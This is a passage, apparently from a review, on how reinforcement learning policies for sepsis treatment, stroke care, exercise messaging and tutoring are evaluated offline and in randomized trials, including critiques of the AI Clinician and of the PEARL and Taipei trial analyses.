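Fitted Q-evaluation (FQE) avoids long products of weights, but its regression must extrapolate wherever the log has few examples. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) therefore treats a result as more credible when FQE and a doubly robust estimate agree, since FQE fails through extrapolation and the doubly robust estimate through extreme weights. The two estimates can still agree and be wrong if they share a problem such as unmeasured confounding.

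Estimators can give very different values even for the policy that produced the data. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Management*, Purwanti, Hasya Puspa Kasih and Chandra Satria Arisgraha (2026) estimated that their policy beat clinicians by 0.3 to 0.7 points on three estimators. But weighted importance sampling gave the clinicians' policy a value of 8.60, and FQE gave it 17.76. If both figures are on the same scale, the gap between them is more than ten times the estimated improvement.

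### The AI Clinician

The best-known attempt to learn a treatment policy from hospital records concerns sepsis, a reaction to infection that damages the organs. Doctors support the patient's blood pressure with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that narrow the blood vessels, but the right doses are uncertain. *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) presented a system that recommends doses of both every four hours.

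The researchers trained an AI policy to choose doses for sepsis patients, using 17,083 intensive care admissions at one American teaching hospital from the public MIMIC-III database. They sorted each four-hour block of a patient's data into one of 750 states and the doses into 25 combinations. The reward was 100 if the patient survived for 90 days and −100 if not. They built 500 models, kept the one with the best lower confidence bound on its estimated value, and tested it on 79,073 admissions to 128 other hospitals. Weighted importance sampling gave the AI policy a median value of 84.5 and the doctors' policy 56.9. Mortality was also lowest among patients whose doctors had happened to give doses close to those the AI policy recommended. Imperial College London announced the work under the headline "AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients".

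The size of the estimate is a reason to doubt it. Without discounting, a value of 84.5 corresponds to about 8 percent of patients dying, and discounting would lower that percentage further. The actual death rate in the test hospitals was 16.4 percent. The same paper notes that attempts to reduce sepsis mortality with new treatments had all failed for 10 to 15 years, so a policy that halved deaths just by adjusting two familiar drugs would be extraordinary.

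A few months earlier, Gottesman and colleagues, including three of the AI Clinician's developers, had published a paper showing how such estimates go wrong. They trained a similar policy on the same database and held back 3,855 patients for testing. On average, only 25 of those patients had received exactly the treatments the policy recommended, so the estimate depended on them alone. These 25 patients also had unusually short stays, averaging 3.7 four-hour intervals compared with a typical 13. Even a policy that always chose the doctors' most common action matched only 167 patients.

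One of their estimators ranked a policy of never giving either drug above every alternative, because the only patients whose care matched that policy were too healthy to need treatment. The learned policies also tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Nearly all of those patients had received aggressive treatment and many had died, so the algorithm recommended the option with no bad results on record. The recommendations were also unstable. When the team regrouped patients into 100 states from different random starting points, the new policies agreed with the original only 26 percent of the time.

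The finding that patients did best when their doses matched the policy's recommendation is also weak evidence for the policy. Gottesman and colleagues plotted mortality against the gap between the actual and recommended doses. They found the same U-shaped curve, with mortality lowest where the doses matched, for a policy that chose doses at random and for one that never treated anyone. Sicker patients receive larger doses, so almost any policy that recommends mostly small doses will appear to do best where doctors agree with it.

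Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, applied these concerns to the AI Clinician itself. They pointed out that in the original paper's results, giving no drugs usually scored higher than the doctors did. They argued that the evaluation largely left out hard cases, because a patient's death barely counted against the policy when its choices differed from the doctors'. They also objected to the four-hour blocks, because blood pressure can collapse and then recover within one block after a doctor gives a vasopressor. The record would then show a patient with normal pressure receiving the drug. Their attempted reproduction used 5,366 patients and produced a policy that left one patient untreated through hours of dangerously low pressure.

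Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. They rightly objected that the reproduction used a different model and only patients who had received both drugs, and that a single patient proves little. They agreed that the no-drug estimate reflects only the healthiest patients, but argued, less convincingly, that the same bias could not explain their own policy's score because the policy recommended more vasopressors than doctors gave. That rules out one kind of unrepresentative patient, but a high score could still come from other kinds. They also reported that in more than two thirds of states, doctors had taken the recommended action over 5 percent of the time. That shows some overlap for a single decision, but even if doctors chose the recommended dose half the time, only about one stay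 in 8,000 would match for 13 decisions in a row.

Komorowski and colleagues described the system as a proof of concept that was far from ready for patients, and began testing it in stages. Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, assessed its recommendations against four clinical hazards. The Health Research Authority's *AI Clinician XP1* record describes a study in two British hospital trusts, which received a favourable ethics opinion in January 2022. The system would first run in "shadow mode", with its recommendations hidden from the doctors on duty, and would later show them. A follow-up study, *AI Clinician XP2* (2023), planned to include 64 participants and have senior doctors judge the advice in real time. Its registry entry has not changed since February 2023 and lists its status as unknown. Festor, Nagendran and colleagues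 (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, put physicians in a simulated ward with a mannequin and observed how they handled safe and unsafe advice.

None of these studies randomized patients to care with or without the system, so its effect on survival remains unknown eight years after the original claim. *From Protocols to Phenotypes*, a review from September 2026, still uses it as an example in a field where most models remain at the development or validation stage. Randomized evaluations are scarce outside sepsis too. The University of Cambridge's *How can we… use AI to support clinical decision-making in intensive care?* (2026) reports that researchers worldwide had published only 86 randomized evaluations of machine learning in real clinical settings up to 2024.

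### A gain that faded in stroke data

More patients and a better estimator do not remove confounding. Rhee (2026), in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, trained policies to choose clot-preventing drugs after a stroke, using 44,894 patients from a Korean registry of 129,033. The reward was based mainly on a disability score three months later, from 0 (no symptoms) to 6 (death). Under FQE, the new policy's estimated value was 0.0069 higher than the doctors' (p = 0.048). When Rhee added a penalty for patients who got worse in the first three days, the difference grew to 0.0101 (p = 0.0002).

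Rhee suspected that these rewards mostly reflected how ill patients had been on arrival. To check, he trained a separate model to predict each patient's disability score from information available before treatment, and rewarded the policy only for doing better than the prediction:

$$r = -\frac{\text{disability score} - \hat{f}(x_0)}{6}$$

Here $x_0$ is the patient's condition at admission. The advantage fell to 0.0033 (p = 0.13), and to 0.0025 (p = 0.29) after a similar correction to the penalty for early worsening.

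In theory, this subtraction should not change the differences between policies, because the prediction depends only on the patient's condition before treatment and so lowers every policy's true value by the same amount. But the estimated advantage shrank, which suggests that FQE had not fully adjusted for severity and that its estimate for the policy was too high because of healthier patients. The three-month comparison does not fully isolate the effect of the subtraction, because the original reward also included an extra penalty for death and a bonus for near-complete recovery, which the corrected one leaves out. A second test, on disability after one year, is more persuasive because the final rewards differed only in whether Rhee subtracted the average score or each patient's predicted score. The estimated advantage fell from 0.0133 (p = 0.001) with the average score to −0.0004 with the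 predicted score.

The correction may remove some real benefit along with the bias, up to 27 percent in Rhee's more cautious estimate. The effect would still be very small if that much were restored. One point on the disability scale equals 0.167 in these units, so even the most favourable three-month figure, 0.0101, is 6 percent of a point.

Rhee turned the analysis into a six-step checklist for policies learned from patient records. The E-value in the third step measures how strongly an unrecorded factor would have to be linked to both treatment and outcome to explain the result away.

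| Step | Check | Result in the stroke data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Report FQE, and do not rely on the learning algorithm's own value estimates if they are at least twice as large | They were 5 to 131 times as large |
| 2 | Require an effective sample size of at least 10 percent before using importance sampling | 0.21 percent |
| 3 | Calculate an E-value for unmeasured confounding | 18.37 for the 0.0101 advantage, an apparent pass |
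| 4 | Remove predicted prognosis from the reward and estimate again | Advantage no longer distinguishable from zero |
| 5 | Compare with causal methods that do not use reinforcement learning | No significant reduction in further strokes |
| 6 | Check whether results for subgroups are stable | Differences between hospitals vanished; a larger effect in severe strokes remained as a hypothesis |

The third and fourth rows show why the checklist needs both. An E-value of 18.37 would normally suggest a result that is hard to explain away, but E-values concern factors missing from the data, and the problem here came from severity, which the registry had recorded. Rhee applied the checklist to three prominent papers, including the AI Clinician and *Deep reinforcement learning extracts the optimal sepsis treatment policy from treatment records*, which had estimated survival gains of up to 10.03 percent.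 None reported FQE or the last three steps, so their claims remain unchecked, though not shown to be false. The checklist comes from a single registry and has not yet been tested elsewhere.

### Simulated patients and students

A simulator can generate unlimited data for any policy, which removes the shortage of matching sequences, but its estimates depend on how accurately it represents the people involved. Engineers can build a racing simulator from known physics, but nobody has comparable equations for how a child learns fractions or how a patient responds to a drug, so developers usually fit simulators of people to past data.

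Komorowski and colleagues checked their model of sepsis by generating 2.5 million simulated stays under the doctors' policy. Predicted mortality was 22.47 percent and actual mortality was 22.5 percent. This confirms that the model reproduces what happened under the treatments doctors gave. But it is weak evidence that the model is accurate for treatments they seldom gave, and the new policy's predicted advantage depends on those.

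The danger is greatest when developers test a policy in the same model they used to train it. Training searches for actions that the model predicts will do well, but some of them look good only because the model is wrong, and testing in the same model repeats the error. Gottesman and colleagues found this with their sepsis policy. On their scale, the doctors' policy was worth about 30, and one under which nobody died would be worth about 50. Their model estimated the learned policy's value at about 70, which would require every patient to survive and to leave intensive care in less than half the usual time.

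The same thing can happen with simulated students. Suppose a tutor has eight exercises to teach two skills, and each exercise has a 0.3 probability of teaching the skill it covers if the student doesn't know it yet. A fixed tutor alternates between the skills. An adaptive tutor drills the first until the student has learned it, then spends the remaining exercises on the second. If students never forget, they end up knowing 1.69 skills on average with the adaptive tutor and 1.52 with the fixed one. If each exercise on one skill also carries a 20 percent chance of making the student forget the other, the adaptive tutor, which never returns to the first skill, drops to 1.08 and the fixed tutor to 1.11. A developer who designed and tested the adaptive tutor on simulated students who never forget would report an 11 percent improvement that real students might not show.

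Doroudi, Aleven and Brunskill proposed a remedy in *Robust Evaluation Matrix* (2017). Developers run every candidate policy in several models of how students learn, and prefer one policy to another only if it does better in all of them. In the example, adding the model with forgetting would be enough to withdraw the claim that the adaptive tutor is better. The method works only if the models differ in ways that affect which policy does better. If they all leave out forgetting, or boredom, the wrong policy could come out ahead in every model.

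### What offline evidence can decide

Offline evidence is better at ruling policies out than at proving them good. A team can reject a policy that does clearly worse than current practice on several estimators, or one whose advantage disappears under a reasonable change to the reward or the simulator. It can also reject a high-scoring policy because of the actions it recommends. *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (2026) argues that standard scores cannot show whether a policy follows clinical principles. It proposes changing a patient's recorded measurements in a controlled way to check whether the policy's recommended doses change as treatment guidelines require. Such a test can identify a policy that withholds vasopressors as blood pressure falls, without harming any patients.

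A low effective sample size means there is too little relevant data to tell whether the policy is good or bad. Gottesman and colleagues advise staying close to what doctors already do and recommending several options with probabilities, because both increase the number of past cases relevant to the new policy. However, the data can then support only modest improvements.

Even a reliable estimate of a policy's average performance can hide poor results in the cases where people most need help. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) evaluated a sepsis adviser on 6,928 patients who were not in its training data. Using weighted importance sampling, they estimated that it scored 2.97 points above the doctors overall (95 percent interval 1.22 to 4.61). Among patients with abnormal readings in several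 organ systems, it scored an estimated 2.98 points below them, although that interval included zero (−6.24 to 1.38). The drop from simpler to more complex cases was statistically significant.

The same team then showed the adviser's recommendations to physicians in an experiment with 228 participants and six complex written cases. A panel of experts had rated every possible treatment beforehand. Always following the single recommended treatment would have produced the best choice in 31.8 percent of decisions, but physicians who saw it made the best choice in 56.3 percent, often by changing a poor recommendation to a similar treatment. Physicians without advice made the best choice in 47.1 percent, and the difference between the two groups was suggestive but not conclusive (p = 0.077). Off-policy evaluation estimates what happens if everyone follows the policy. When people can change the advice,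 that estimate can be too low or too high, and finding out which requires a test with people.

Offline evaluation can work well for choosing what to test, especially where mistakes do little harm and data is plentiful. In *Offline Policy Evaluation Across Representations with Applications to Educational Games*, Mandel, Liu and colleagues used it to select policies for ordering the concepts in an educational game, then tried the best ones on 2,000 students. The adaptive policy raised the students' achievement-based reward by 32 percent and beat both a random order and one chosen by experts. Most offline methods evaluate a fixed policy, so a team that plans to let its system keep learning needs another approach. In *Offline Evaluation of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Mandel, Liu and colleagues used old data to estimate how an algorithm would improve as it gains experience. Both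 kinds of estimate help a team decide which candidates to test in a randomized trial.

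## Comparing the system with alternatives in a randomized trial

A randomized trial can show whether people do better with a system than with an alternative, but the answer depends on decisions the team makes beforehand. The team has to choose the alternative, decide whether to randomize individuals or groups, set the trial's length and register its main analysis. It also has to recruit enough people to distinguish a realistic effect from chance, and keep the trial groups intact until the end.

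### What each comparator isolates

PEARL, the trial of exercise messages, compared its reinforcement learning system with no messages, messages chosen at random and messages chosen by a fixed rule. Lee and colleagues randomly assigned 13,463 Fitbit users to the four groups for 60 days, and the three groups that got messages received one a day. The table shows how much more one group's daily steps rose than another's, relative to the month before the trial.

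| Comparison | First month | Second month | What the difference tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm vs no messages | +296 | +210 | The whole package |
| Algorithm vs random choice | +218 | +147 | Learning which messages to send |
| Algorithm vs fixed rule | +238 | +135 | Adapting to behaviour instead of relying on a survey |
| Random choice vs no messages | +78 | +63 | Receiving messages at all |

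In the first month, the algorithm's lead over no messages was 296, made up of its lead over randomly chosen messages (218) and their lead over no messages (78). About three quarters of the estimated benefit therefore came from the algorithm's choice of messages. Randomly chosen messages had no detectable effect.

The fixed rule used a survey of what kept participants from exercising. Each day it drew a message theme at random, with more weight on themes that matched the person's biggest obstacles, and it favoured the time of day the person preferred. Comparing the algorithm with this rule tests whether continuing to learn from behaviour is better than asking people once. The answer depends on how good the rule is, and this one did no better than random choice. It sent many messages about using the surroundings to exercise, which users disliked because the suggestions often required sidewalks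 or stairs that weren't there.

PEARL also had no comparison group that could separate the effect of learning from that of personalization. The algorithm sent 10 percent more messages about people's ability to exercise than random choice did, and 7 percent more in the afternoon. If most users respond best to the same kind of message at the same time, a simple rule of sending everyone an ability message at 3 p.m. might have produced much of the gain. Testing this would require another group that receives the single message type and time that work best for the whole population.

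Comparing a learning algorithm with random choice isolates the effect of learning only if both groups receive the same amount of contact. Aguilera, Arévalo Avalos and colleagues (2024), in *Effectiveness of a Digital Health Intervention Leveraging Reinforcement Learning*, made this comparison in DIAMANTE, a 24-week trial of text messages for people with diabetes and symptoms of depression. Either method could skip a message. Random choice skipped the motivational message 24 percent of the time, and the algorithm skipped it 9 percent of the time. For messages about the previous day's steps, the figures were 20 and 6 percent. The algorithm's group therefore received more messages as well as different ones, and the trial cannot separate the effect of sending more messages from the effect of choosing them differently.

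### Randomizing people or groups

PEARL randomized individuals, which is the natural choice when one person's messages have no effect on anyone else. Teams sometimes randomize whole schools or clinics instead, so that participants in different groups don't share what they receive. This costs precision, because people in the same school tend to resemble one another. If each school has $m$ participants and differences between schools account for a fraction $\rho$ of the variation in the outcome, the variance of the estimate grows by a factor of

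$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

In *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a programming tutor with 770 students from ten high schools in Taipei, randomizing individual students. If they had randomized schools instead, and 10 percent of the variation in exam scores lay between schools, then with 77 students per school the variance of the estimated effect would have been 8.6 times as large. The 770 students would have provided about as much information as 90 independent ones.

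When a trial randomizes individuals, classmates can end up in different groups and help each other. The Taipei students logged in with government accounts tied to their school records, which made it hard to use someone else's version of the tutor, but they could still talk to each other. Such help would probably make the groups more alike and the estimated effect too small. In markets, participants affect one another enough that trials need different designs. Micro-randomized trials, which randomize again at every decision, measure the effect of a single message rather than the effect of months of use.

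### How long to run the trial

A trial needs to last as long as the benefit its developers want to claim. In PEARL, the algorithm's lead over no messages was smaller in the second month, but the evidence that the effect was fading is weak. In a separate model of the daily counts, the lead changed by −0.6 steps a day, with a 95 percent confidence interval of −3.4 to 2.2. Over 60 days, that range runs from the lead shrinking by about 200 steps to it growing by about 130. The trial was too short to show whether the benefit would last a year.

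Learning systems also take time to improve because they start with little data. Throughout the trial, PEARL's algorithm chose at random from the twelve combinations of theme and time on 20 to 30 percent of occasions. The trial's result includes any benefit lost through these random choices. People who joined after the algorithm had learned more might do better than the participants, or worse if the messages had lost their novelty by then.

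### Registering the main comparison

When a team registers a trial, it publishes the main outcome, the comparisons and the exclusions before it sees the results. Otherwise it could try several analyses and present the most favourable one as the plan. This is easiest when the results are mixed. *Reinforcement Learning for the Adaptive Scheduling of Educational Activities*, a study of online courses, reports that its algorithm compared favourably with two other methods on learning gains, the number of assignments and dropout "as a whole". Such a conclusion means little unless the team decided beforehand how much weight to give each measure.

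PEARL's main outcome was the change in daily steps in the second month. It had four prespecified primary comparisons: random choice against no messages, the fixed rule against random choice, the algorithm against random choice, and the algorithm against the fixed rule. None was statistically significant. The algorithm's 210-step lead over no messages had a p-value of 0.012, but neither that comparison nor any of the first-month results was among the four. The abstract leads with the first-month gains, while the paper's conclusion states that the primary outcome was not significant.

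Lee and colleagues adjusted the four p-values with the Benjamini-Hochberg method, which limits the share of false discoveries among results called significant. The method multiplies the smallest p-value by 4, the next by 4/2, the third by 4/3 and the largest by 1. It then lowers any value that exceeds the one after it to match that value. The unadjusted p-value for the algorithm's lead over random choice was 0.076, which becomes 0.304. For its lead over the fixed rule, the p-value was 0.098, which becomes about 0.195. Because 0.304 exceeds 0.195, both comparisons have an adjusted p-value of about 0.195.

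### Counting everyone as assigned

Randomization makes groups comparable only at the start. If people leave for reasons connected with their treatment, the remaining groups may no longer be comparable. The standard protection is intention-to-treat analysis, which counts every person as part of their assigned group, whether or not they used the system.

PEARL did not follow this rule. The analysis covered 7,711 people, or 57 percent of those randomized, although the paper gives the figure as 68 percent. To be included, people had to have averaged below 8,000 steps a day before the trial. This requirement does not bias the comparison, because a person's group could not have affected their earlier step count. People also needed at least seven days with 500 or more steps in the baseline month and in each month of the trial, as a sign that they were wearing their device. The messages could have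 affected who met this requirement during the trial, so it could bias the comparison.

The analysis included 58.6 percent of the people who received the algorithm's messages and 54.9 percent of those who received none. If the messages had no influence on who stayed in the analysis, a gap this large would occur in about two of every thousand trials. A larger share of the no-message group also withdrew, 13.5 percent compared with 10.6 percent of everyone else. Participants had been told during consent that their group would determine what kind of messages they received, so people who received none could guess which group they were in.

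The bias could have understated or overstated the algorithm's benefit. Messages might have kept less active people wearing their devices, which would lower the average in the algorithm's group. They might instead have irritated inactive people into taking their devices off, which would raise it. The comparison with random messages is less prone to this bias because both groups received a message every day and the analysis kept similar shares of the two groups (58.6 and 57.0 percent).

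The exit survey gives another reason to prefer measured step counts to opinions. Only 28 percent of participants answered it. Nearly half of the respondents in the no-message group said they would recommend the messages to friends or family, although they had never received one. Among respondents who had received the algorithm's messages, the figure was 78 percent.

### How many people a trial needs

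By convention, teams plan for an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect they care about. With the usual threshold of p < 0.05, the smallest effect a trial can detect this reliably is about 2.8 times the standard error:

$$(1.96 + 0.84) \times SE \approx 2.8 \times SE$$

PEARL's standard errors for the second month were about 83 steps, so it could reliably detect only effects of about 230 steps or more. If the algorithm's true advantage over random messages were the observed 147 steps, a trial like this would reach p < 0.05 only about four times in ten. The lack of significance is therefore poor evidence that the advantage had disappeared.

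The standard errors are probably too large. They match the values one gets from the published spreads of step counts by treating each person's baseline and follow-up months as data from two different people. Active people tend to stay active, so analyzing each person's own change should be more precise. If the two months had a correlation of 0.5, the standard error for the comparison with random messages would fall from 83 to about 60, and the 147-step lead would be about 2.5 standard errors from zero. Reanalyzing the existing data might settle whether that lead is more than chance.

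The same reasoning gives the number of people a new trial needs. If $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the outcome and $\delta$ the effect the team wants to detect, each group needs about

$$n \approx 16\left(\frac{\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2$$

people. The REINFORCE trial shows what happens when the guess for $\sigma$ is wrong. Lauffenburger, Yom-Tov and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of using reinforcement learning to personalize communication on medication adherence*, studied 60 people with type 2 diabetes for six months. Electronic pill bottles recorded when the patients took their medication. Half of the patients received a daily text message from an algorithm, and the rest received none apart from set-up texts. The team wanted to detect a difference of 10 percentage points and expected a standard deviation of 12.5, which requires about 25 people per group. The actual standard deviation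 was about 30, which would have required about 144.

Patients who received the messages took 74.3 percent of their doses on average, and the others took 67.7 percent. This raw gap of 6.6 points has a standard error of nearly 8, so it could easily be due to chance. Adjusting for initial differences between the groups, such as education and number of medications, roughly doubled the estimate to 13.6 points (95 percent interval 1.7 to 27.1, p = 0.047). Adjustment is legitimate, and the analysis counted all 60 patients in their assigned groups, but a result that depends this much on adjustment is fragile.

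REINFORCE also cannot show that personalization helped, because no group received generic messages. Lauffenburger and colleagues acknowledge this and explain that they left out such a group partly to test the largest effect the programme could have. As evidence that the algorithm learned, they report that by the end, the features of each day's message explained over 40 percent of the variation in whether patients took their pills. The messages and the behaviour had become more closely related, but an algorithm that sent one style to reliable patients and another to forgetful ones would produce the same pattern even if the messages had no effect.

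DIAMANTE had random messages as a comparator but faced a different problem of small numbers, which is that chance can leave the groups unequal at the start. The team planned for 276 participants, recruited 195 during the pandemic and analysed 168, leaving out people who never properly installed the app and those with too little or faulty step data. The published model gives these results:

| Group | Estimated daily steps at start | Gain over 24 weeks | Estimated daily steps at end |
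|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | 3,197 | 606 | 3,803 |
| Random messages | 3,698 | 59 | 3,757 |
| Weekly mood question only | 3,480 | 136 | 3,616 |

Aguilera and colleagues emphasize that the algorithm's group increased its daily steps by 19 percent, a significantly faster rise than in the other two groups. But that group started lowest, and by the end it walked only 46 more steps a day than the group that received random messages. If its low start was partly due to chance, some of the gain was a return to normal.

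The published interval for the gain, 2.45 to 4.78 extra steps per day of the trial, is probably also too narrow. The statistical model included a separate starting level for each person but only one trend for each group, so it counted lasting differences between people's trends as daily noise. With only about 55 people in each group, a few whose walking rose steadily for unrelated reasons could move the group's trend.

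A larger trial by some of the same researchers found no clear benefit from learning. Arévalo Avalos, Rosales and colleagues (2025, *Personalizing a mental health texting intervention using reinforcement learning*) tested 60 days of messages with tips from cognitive and dialectical behaviour therapy. All 1,121 participants received a daily question about their mood. One group also received tips chosen by an algorithm, and another received random tips. Depression scores fell by 3.14 points with the algorithm, 2.50 with random tips and 2.66 with the mood question alone. Chance could easily explain these differences (p = 0.23). For anxiety, the p-value was 0.053. Scores fell by about a quarter across the whole trial, so a before-and-after comparison would have made the algorithm look very effective.

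The trial team removed 97 people from the algorithm's group, and none from the other groups, because a coding error had kept them from receiving the intended messages. An intention-to-treat analysis would have included them, since such errors are part of deploying software. The final count is also puzzling, because equal assignment of the 1,272 people enrolled would have left at most about 327 in that group after the removal, but the paper reports 378.

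### The Taipei tutoring trial

Chung and colleagues chose the comparator for their Taipei trial more carefully than most researchers do. All students took the same ten-module Python course from February to June 2025, with the same video lectures, bank of practice problems and chatbot. The team randomly assigned half of the students to a fixed sequence of problems from easy to hard in each module. For the other half, an algorithm chose the difficulty of each next problem. Everyone had to solve at least two problems at each of the three harder levels in every module. Separately, the team randomly assigned each student's chatbot one of three teaching styles. The styles made no significant difference to exam scores, and adjusting for them barely changed the estimated effect of problem order.

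The algorithm has to estimate how much a student knows. Students could resubmit an answer until it was right, so eventually succeeding did not show how much they knew, and typing errors inflated the number of submissions. The team used a language model to read each student's successive attempts and count only those that changed the program's logic. This count explained 14 percent of the variation in students' later results, compared with 8 percent for the raw number of submissions.

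The algorithm uses these counts to update the probabilities of several possible descriptions of the student, each with a starting level, a learning speed and a ceiling. It then simulates many sequences of problems, picks the one with the best predicted result, and assigns its first problem. It repeats this after the student solves that problem.

The primary outcome was a written exam that students took at school without digital devices and that outside graders marked. This is an unusually good outcome measure for such a system because the algorithm didn't train on it and students couldn't use the chatbot to answer. Students with the adaptive order scored 0.156 standard deviations higher (p = 0.031), or 0.150 after adjustment for background, school and grade. The range within two standard errors of the adjusted estimate is about 0.02 to 0.28.

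Chung and colleagues compare the gain to as much as six to nine months of schooling. That conversion comes from estimates of how much general skills grow in a school year, so it is of little use for judging gains in a first course in Python, where students can learn a lot in five months.

The analysis left out 277 of the 1,047 students who enrolled. Of these, 94 had no exam result and 29 had been flagged for cheating, most likely because their classroom misunderstood the instructions. The other 154 were final-year students, excluded because technical delays had left them without the adaptive algorithm for about half of their course. The team had registered the first two exclusions but not the third. The exclusions removed almost equal shares of the two groups (26.7 and 26.2 percent). Random assignment also can't affect which year a student is in, so leaving out the final-year students does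 not unbalance the comparison.

Excluding those students means the trial estimates what the system does when it works as intended, rather than what the deployment achieved, delays included. When they are included, the gain falls to about 0.115 standard deviations, just short of significance. Chung and colleagues report both results. The gain is credible but not secure, because it is significant only with the exclusion, which the team decided on after registration.

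The benefit appeared mainly among beginners, who gained 0.215 standard deviations (p = 0.012), while students with some Python experience gained 0.008 (p = 0.94). These separate results don't establish that the effect differed between the groups, and a direct test of the difference gave p = 0.066, so the pattern is suggestive. The pattern makes sense, since experienced students can get through a badly paced sequence without much harm.

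Students with the adaptive order received harder problems on average, and the trial does not rule out that they learned more because of the difficulty rather than because the order was adapted to each student. Chung and colleagues argue against this explanation using an earlier pilot in which difficulty varied at random. Among 28 students, one extra level of difficulty was associated with exam scores 0.417 standard deviations higher (standard error 0.358). They interpret this as no effect because it was not statistically significant. But if the estimate were right, raising average difficulty by little more than a third of a level would account for the whole gain in the main trial.

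In the pilot, harder problems seemed to help mainly experienced students, the opposite of the pattern in the main trial. That counts somewhat against the explanation, though 28 students are too few to settle it. A better test would add a yoked comparator, a third group in which each student receives the sequence the algorithm chose for another student. The yoked group and the algorithm group would then face equally hard problems, but only the algorithm group would have sequences fitted to each student.

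### Why the engagement result is weaker

Chung and colleagues also conclude that the adaptive order worked by increasing students' engagement, which they measured as time spent on the platform and number of attempts. They used mediation analysis, which divides an effect into a part that passes through some intermediate variable and a part that doesn't. Write $T$ for a student's assigned group, $M$ for time spent and $Y$ for the exam score. Leaving out the background variables, the analysis fits two equations:

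$$M = aT + \text{error}, \qquad Y = c\,T + bM + \text{error}$$

The indirect effect through time is $a \times b$, and the direct effect is $c$. The team estimated an indirect effect of 0.193 standard deviations and a direct effect of −0.031, for a total of 0.162 in this sample. With attempts as the mediator instead of time, the estimates were 0.153 and 0.009. If we take these estimates at face value, engagement explains nearly all of the total effect.

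Randomization gives reliable estimates of the total effect and of $a$, the extra time that the adaptive order produced. The estimate of $b$ is less reliable because the trial didn't randomize how long students practised. It compares students who practised more with students who practised less, and those who practised more may also have been more determined, or had better teachers or quieter homes. Such students would score higher even if the extra time taught them nothing, and $b$ would then overstate the effect of time.

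Chung and colleagues measured how sensitive the result is to this problem. The estimated indirect effect falls to zero if the unmeasured influences on time and on exam scores have a correlation of about 0.3. They call this robustness to moderate confounding, but a correlation of 0.3 is plausible when the only information on motivation is a survey question about why students took the course.

Time spent and number of attempts may also not be valid measures of engagement. Students had to solve each problem before moving on, and the two groups completed almost the same number of problems. Harder problems take more time and more attempts, so the increases may reflect difficulty rather than greater interest. A trial could test the engagement explanation by randomly giving some students in each group a reason to practise longer, such as a small reward, and checking whether their scores rose.

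### When reinforcement learning has beaten its comparators in education

The Taipei result comes after several decades of mixed ones. In *Where's the Reward?*, Doroudi, Aleven and Brunskill (2019) reviewed attempts since the 1960s to use reinforcement learning to order teaching activities. In more than half of the studies that compared such a system with another ordering method, the system did significantly better. These systems succeeded most often when their designers had constrained them with theories from psychology and research on learning. An algorithm that can consider every possible sequence needs far more data than a few hundred students provide, and a good theory rules out many bad sequences. The Taipei designers constrained their algorithm in this way by specifying how practice improves skill, so it only had to estimate each student's learning curve.

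Success also depends on what the system is compared with. Chung and colleagues list earlier trials, including four that used test scores to compare an adaptive order with a simple rule or a standard progression of difficulty. Each of the four had between 69 and 98 students, and none found a significant difference. Trials that compared the system with a random order had more successes, although several also found no significant difference. A random order can put hard problems before the skills they require, which a teacher would avoid, so doing better than a random order may not mean doing better than ordinary teaching.

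The four trials with null results don't contradict the Taipei trial, because they were too small to detect a gain like the one it found. A trial of 98 students can reliably detect only differences of at least about 0.57 standard deviations, or somewhat less if it adjusts for earlier scores. To reliably detect a difference of 0.15 standard deviations, a trial would need about 700 students in each group. Even the Taipei trial, with about 385 in each group, had only around a 60 percent chance of a significant result if the true effect was 0.15. When trials with so low a chance reach significance, they tend to overestimate the effect, because lower estimates would not have been significant. A repeat of the Taipei trial would therefore be more likely to find a smaller gain than a larger one.

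In small trials, researchers are also tempted to look for groups that benefited. *Reinforcement Learning Tutor Better Supported Lower Performers in a Math Task* (Ruan, Nie and colleagues, 2023) reports a trial of a tutor that taught children in grades 3 to 5 about volume through a story. An algorithm chose whether a cartoon guide answered each message with a hint, a guiding question, encouragement or a smiley face. The comparison group did the same mathematics without the story, guide or hints, so the trial tested the tutor as a whole and could not isolate the effect of the algorithm's choices.

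The team ran two studies, the first with an algorithm that was still learning and the second with one that had stopped. In the first, the policy kept changing and had not settled by the end. Children with the tutor improved by 0.84 points on an eight-point test and the others by 0.44, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.2). For the second, the researchers used the data from the first to train a fixed policy and tested it with 35 new children. Those with the tutor gained 0.70 points and the others lost 0.22, which was also not a significant difference (p = 0.28).

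The claim about lower performers in the paper's title is based on children who scored 0 to 2 before the lesson. In the second study, seven such children used the tutor and improved by 2.29 points on average, significantly more than the few in the comparison group (p = 0.013). The result was no longer significant after correction for the number of groups the researchers had tested, and the same comparison in the much larger first study was not significant even before correction. Children with very low scores also tend to do better on a second test regardless of how they are taught, because some of them were unlucky on the first. The results for the Taipei beginners and for the low scorers in these studies both suggest that adaptive teaching helps struggling students most, but a trial that registers such students as its main group would give much stronger evidence.

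## Analysing data collected by an algorithm that was learning

A trial such as PEARL can show whether people walk more with a learning system than without it. Researchers usually also want to learn from the data which messages worked, when they worked, and whether the algorithm learned this. These questions are harder to answer because the algorithm used earlier results to choose what to try next, and many standard methods assume that earlier results did not affect later choices.

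A small example shows what can go wrong. Take a source that gives 0 or 1 with equal probability, and draw from it once. If the result is 0, stop. If it is 1, draw once more, then average the results. Half the time the average is 0. A quarter of the time the draws are 1 and 0, with an average of 0.5, and a quarter of the time they are 1 and 1, with an average of 1. The expected average is

$$0.5 \times 0 + 0.25 \times 0.5 + 0.25 \times 1 = 0.375$$

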